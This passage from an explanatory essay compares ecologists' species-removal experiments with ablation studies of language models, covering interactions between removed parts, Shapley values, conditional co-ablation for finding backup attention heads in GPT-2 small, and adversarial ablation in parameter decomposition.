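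However, Ji and colleagues did not train an equal number of random neurons for comparison. Subramanian and colleagues ran such a control with individual weights in OLMo-1B. Training 4,096 random weights raised accuracy on science questions from 61 to 64 per cent, while training 4,096 "super weights" reduced it to 26 per cent, about chance level. They ran the random control only once, and they chose most of the super weights by size alone, so many may not have been critical. Training whole neurons also differs from training scattered weights. Still, their result shows that a part's importance under ablation is a poor guide to whether training it alone will help.

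### How collapse and self-repair coexist

Llama-7B has a super weight, and Rushing and Nanda found that its later components partly compensate for the loss of some heads. These findings are compatible because a backup can replace a missing head only if the backup itself still works. The super weight is in the third of the model's 32 layers, so almost every component that might compensate for its removal comes later and receives the disturbed stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) gives an example of how far such a disturbance can spread. Many attention heads normally attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Removing what the first MLP adds at that token in Llama-3-8B abolished these sinks throughout the model.

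The acidified lakes are a closer ecological parallel than Paine's shore because acid harmed the species that might otherwise have compensated. This comparison is an inference, and the causes differ, since the acid came from outside the lakes while the disturbance in the model comes from losing one of its own parts.

When an ordinary head is removed, normalisation slightly rescales the residual stream, which contributes to self-repair. But removing a massive activation shortens the affected vector so much that normalisation can do harm by magnifying everything else in it many times over. Qin and colleagues also found critical neurons in the last layers, where a disturbance has less distance to spread but few components remain that could correct it.

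## Removing parts in combination

Removing a whole group, as Ji and colleagues did, does not show which of its members matter, but removing parts one at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. To find those, an experimenter needs a joint removal, which takes out two or more parts together.

The two-consumer model shows how much single removals can miss. With both grazers gone, the resource is limited only by its own crowding. Its equation becomes dR/dt = R(10 − R), and it rises to 10:

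| Removed | Resource settles at | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| C1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| C2 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| C1 and C2 | 10 | 6 |

The joint effect is twice the sum of the single effects. The difference between them is called an interaction:

interaction = joint effect − sum of single effects = 6 − (1.5 + 1.5) = 3.

Adding the results of removing each grazer separately gives a predicted resource level of 7, which is too low. After each single removal, the other grazer multiplies and offsets half of the loss, but no grazer is left to compensate when both are removed.

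Whether two parts appear to interact can also depend on the scale of measurement. In the small language model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines, two parts of the MLPs help to predict a closing angle bracket. Ablating one part lowers the bracket's probability from 54.7 per cent to 15.8, ablating the other lowers it to 24.3, and ablating both lowers it to 4.6. The single losses add up to 69 percentage points but the joint loss is only 50, so the parts seem to overlap. On the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)), the single losses are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint loss is 3.22, almost exactly their sum. The apparent overlap arises because a probability can't fall below zero, which leaves less for the second ablation to remove.

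### Sharing out a joint effect

Each grazer's share of the joint effect of 6 depends on the order of removal. Removing C1 first raises the resource by 1.5, and then removing C2 raises it by another 4.5. If C2 is removed first, its removal adds 1.5 and C1's adds 4.5. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, averages each grazer's effect over all the orders. Each grazer gets (1.5 + 4.5)/2 = 3, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 6.

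For n parts, let v(S) be the effect of removing a set of parts S, and |S| the number of parts in it. The Shapley value of part i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of removal orders in which exactly the parts in S go before i.

The value of 3 equals each grazer's direct effect only because the grazers are identical. If C2 needs more food, so that dC2/dt = C2(R − 4 − C2), the intact community settles at R = 5, C1 = 4 and C2 = 1. C1 then directly lowers the resource by 4 units and C2 by 1 unit. Removing C1 alone raises the resource by 2, removing C2 alone raises it by 0.5, and removing both raises it by 5. The Shapley values are (2 + 4.5)/2 = 3.25 for C1 and (0.5 + 3)/2 = 1.75 for C2. C2's value is higher than its direct effect because the average includes the effect of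 removing C2 when C1 is already missing.

The Shapley value therefore divides the effect of removing everything among the parts without favoring any order of removal. It doesn't show what each part did in the intact system. For example, Suzy's and Billy's throws would each get half of the effect, although only Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

### The number of combinations

A system with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so testing every subset of the 15 species on Paine's strip would take 32,768 plots, before any replicates. Power and colleagues call the number of treatments prohibitive in most communities. Even leaving out only pairs would take 120 mixtures per food source for the 16 marine bacteria that Pearl Mizrahi and colleagues left out one at a time.

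The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than 10⁴³ subsets in all. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues ablated each head once on 48 prompts, which took 2.9 seconds in total on one graphics processor. At that rate, all the pairs would take about three and a half minutes and all the triples under three hours. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the pairs would take about a day and the triples about a year. Testing every pair is therefore feasible, but nobody could find a group of eleven heads, such as three name movers and eight backups, by trying all the combinations.

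An exact Shapley value requires the effect of removing every subset of parts, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the idea to networks by averaging a neuron's effect over many combinations of other neurons. When parts are removed in random order, on average half of the others are already gone when a given part is removed. This estimate is therefore less useful for studying the intact network, because much of it describes badly damaged networks, in which the side effects of ablation may be large.

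More recent work keeps some of the detail that is lost in an average. Gong and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Aghilar and colleagues that describes how redundancy and synergy between parts depend on what else is missing. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which found that patching one component at a time can give a result that includes interactions with other components.

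### How ecologists economise

Ecologists usually test every combination of two or three factors, which is called a factorial design. With two species, this takes four kinds of plot: one with both species, one with neither, and two with one species each. Navarrete and Menge used this design when they removed starfish, whelks or both. Without it, they could not have seen that whelks matter once the starfish are gone.

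*Experimental Removal and Recovery of Subtidal Grazers* reports a similar test with urchins and chitons. After a year of removals, animals attached to the rock covered the most space where both grazers were missing. The effect of removing one grazer depended on whether the other was present and on when the effect was measured. A year after the removals stopped, the plots no longer differed. Seaweed cover changed over time but did not respond strongly to either grazer, so a study that measured only seaweed would probably have missed the interaction.

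Such designs often cover only a few factors. *Heterogeneity of ecological patterns, processes, and funding of marine manipulative field experiments*, a review of work on southeastern Pacific coasts, found that 51.6 per cent of the studies included only two or three treatments. The experimenter has to choose the right species in advance, because a substitute left out of the design can still compensate for the species removed. If the two-consumer model had a third grazer like the others, the resource level with all three present would be 3.25. Removing two grazers would raise it by 2.25, and removing all three by 6.75.

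Wootton (1994), in *Predicting Direct and Indirect Effects*, tried to learn more from fewer removals. Where cages kept birds off patches of rocky shore, goose barnacles increased, while whelks, mussels and acorn barnacles declined. Comparing these patches with open rock showed that birds helped the whelks, but it didn't show how they did so.

Wootton used path analysis, which starts from a diagram with arrows showing which species might directly affect which. For each species, a regression estimates how strongly it depends on every species with an arrow pointing to it. Multiplying the strengths along a path gives an indirect effect. The analysis indicated that birds reduce goose barnacles, that goose barnacles crowd out acorn barnacles, and that whelks eat both kinds. Birds therefore leave whelks with fewer goose barnacles but more acorn barnacles, and the gain was presumably larger than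 the loss. Wootton tested 11 of the predicted interactions in experiments that manipulated birds, whelks and the two barnacles independently, and the results supported all 11.

This is good evidence for the method on that shore. The method also takes little work, since, as Power and colleagues point out, an ecologist has to manipulate only one or two strongly interacting species and monitor the rest. If the arrows and their strengths are right, ecologists can use them to predict the effects of joint removals that nobody has carried out. In the two-consumer model, the resource settles at R = 10 − C1 − C2, and setting both grazers to zero gives the correct answer of 10.

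The arrows are hard to estimate. Wootton told Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Wootton 1994*, that the classical method may fail to separate the effects that two species have on each other, such as a predator and its prey. For example, suppose sites in the two-consumer model differ only in how much of the resource they could support without grazers (7, 10 or 13 units). The resource settles at 3, 4 and 5 units, with 2, 3 and 4 of each grazer, respectively. Because grazers and food rise together from site to site, a regression would estimate that grazers increase the food they eat.

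Wootton also accepted a criticism from the ecologists Petraitis and Dunham that a species' apparent strength depends partly on how much its numbers vary. Bird numbers varied little naturally on that shore, so without the cages the analysis would probably have missed the birds' effects. Each arrow added to the path diagram also requires more replicate plots. Wootton thought this requirement might explain why few ecologists have combined experiments with path analysis. Even so, the method had so far worked better than the more mechanistic alternative Wootton proposed.

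### Ranking heads by how their effects grow

With a network, researchers can run any joint ablation they can afford, so their main problem is choosing which ones to run. Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads already known to matter, the primary set, and look for the heads that become important without it. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, their method, conditional co-ablation, has four steps:

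1. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and measure how much the logits change.
2. Ablate the three name movers together and record the new logits.
3. With the name movers still ablated, ablate each of the other heads in turn and measure how much the logits change from step 2.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size in step 3, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero because it does not affect the probabilities.

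Comparing steps 1 and 3 is like Navarrete and Menge's comparison of whelks with and without starfish, although this parallel is an inference. A network researcher can make the comparison for every head and avoid the differences between plots. The procedure takes 283 ablation runs over the prompts. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. With three name movers, each head has seven such interactions: three with one name mover, three with a pair, and one with all three. Measuring only the three pairwise interactions for every head would take 567 runs.

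They also prove that measurements of a head in the intact model can fail to identify a backup. In their construction, the support for an answer is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it has gone, and b is the output of a backup, normally 1. An irrelevant head also outputs 1, but nothing depends on it. The support for the answer is then:

| | No other ablation | Backup ablated | Irrelevant head ablated |
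|---|---|---|---|
| Primary set present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary set removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, ablating either the backup or the irrelevant head has no effect. Small changes to b don't distinguish the two heads either, because the answer's sensitivity to b is 1 − q, which is zero while the primary set is present. Any score calculated only from a head's own activation, sensitivity and single-ablation effect is therefore the same for both heads, which differ only in the bottom row.

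The proof doesn't cover every kind of evidence from an intact model. Gong and colleagues could also find the backup name movers fairly well by checking which heads' outputs grow and shrink with those of the name movers, or which heads attend to the right name. The first check still requires knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing how the task works.

### How well the method finds backups

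Gong and colleagues' method scored 0.941 at ranking backup name movers above other heads, where guessing scores 0.5. The best standard method for estimating importance in the intact model, which uses gradients, scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing effects before and after the removal. However, only four of the method's top eight heads are among the eight known backups.

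Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable damage would bring out the same backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the change in the output, and their depth in the network. When the method started from these sets instead of the name movers, it scored about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This is strong evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

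The joint removals show how well the two groups hide each other. The table gives the average fall in the margin between the right and wrong names, which was 2.57 in the intact model:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does slightly less damage than the effects of removing heads one at a time would suggest, but removing both groups does 1.9 times as much as those effects would suggest. If we treat each group as one part, the Shapley values are (0.28 + 1.00)/2 = 0.64 for the name movers and (0.30 + 1.02)/2 = 0.66 for the backups. These are almost equal, even though in the intact model the name movers directly add 2.52 to the margin and the backups only 0.57. Shapley values would therefore be a poor guide here to which heads normally contribute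 most to the margin.

Removing all 11 heads still leaves about half of the margin, so the known backups can't account for all of the compensation. When only the name movers were removed, the combined direct contribution of the 133 heads in neither group rose from −0.77 to 0.39. This increase is about as large as the backups' own, and some of it must come from the heads that normally suppress the right name.

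Gong and colleagues then tested whether their top eight heads complete the known circuit. They replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages and measured how far removing the name movers lowered the margin. The margin should fall by the same amount in a complete circuit as in the full model, and they call the difference between the two falls incompleteness. Adding the eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. But adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, and only one of those heads was a known backup. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

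Evidence from other mechanisms is also weaker. In 11 of 12 tests, which covered four kinds of primary set, the growth in a head's effect correlated positively with the repair the head carried out, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The main limit is that an analyst has to supply the primary set. Part of the set can be enough, since starting from a single name mover worked about as well as starting from all three. But a wrong guess can ruin the search, and adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74. The primary set is also hard to find by ablation if backups compensate for its removal.

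The original problem can also recur among the backups. Suppose two backups can each fully replace the primary set. With the primary set gone, ablating either backup changes nothing because the other takes over, so neither backup's measured effect grows. Ablating both together would reveal their role, but the ranking doesn't show that this test is needed.

### Searching for the most damaging combination

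Another way to test fewer combinations is to search for the one that does the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere, uses such searches to divide the weights of a four-layer network with 67 million parameters into parts. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction in the output. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use.

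A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at every position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is g, an ablation may multiply the subcomponent by any number between g and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays intact, and one with importance 0 can be weakened or removed. The output should stay nearly the same for any combination of these numbers.

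Nobody can test every combination, so the researchers use gradient ascent, which adjusts the numbers step by step in whatever direction changes the output most. The resulting combinations are called adversarial ablations. Training then improves the decomposition against both these and random combinations.

The search can expose a circuit that passes easier tests. After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found a circuit of six subcomponents that seemed to explain this:

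| Treatment of everything outside the six | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.586 |
| Removed completely | 0.895 |
| Weakened at random | 0.969 |
| Weakened adversarially | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents are sufficient when all the others are removed, and random ablations suggest that the others only interfere. But some combinations of these supposedly unimportant subcomponents push the model towards other words even when the six are present. By pruning against adversarial ablations, the researchers found a circuit of 150 subcomponents that kept the probability at 0.443. They conclude that even this larger circuit misses some of the relevant computation.

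Adversarial ablation also detects perfect substitutes, which single ablations miss. The search would remove both parts and find the damage, so at least one must be listed as important. The test still can't show which of them the network was using.

The researchers are unsure how much robustness to require. If they require too little, a decomposition could amount to a lookup table, with a separate made-up component for each text that produces the right output when all the others are off. Explanations of different texts would then not combine into an explanation of the network. If they require too much, the search can exploit random interference from unused circuitry and rule out decompositions that seem reasonable.

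The choice matters in their own decomposition. They measured the disturbance as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after about 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320. A subcomponent can therefore look safe to remove in a short search but not in a longer one. They say they have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest requiring robustness to the ablations someone might realistically perform, on the texts that person cares about.
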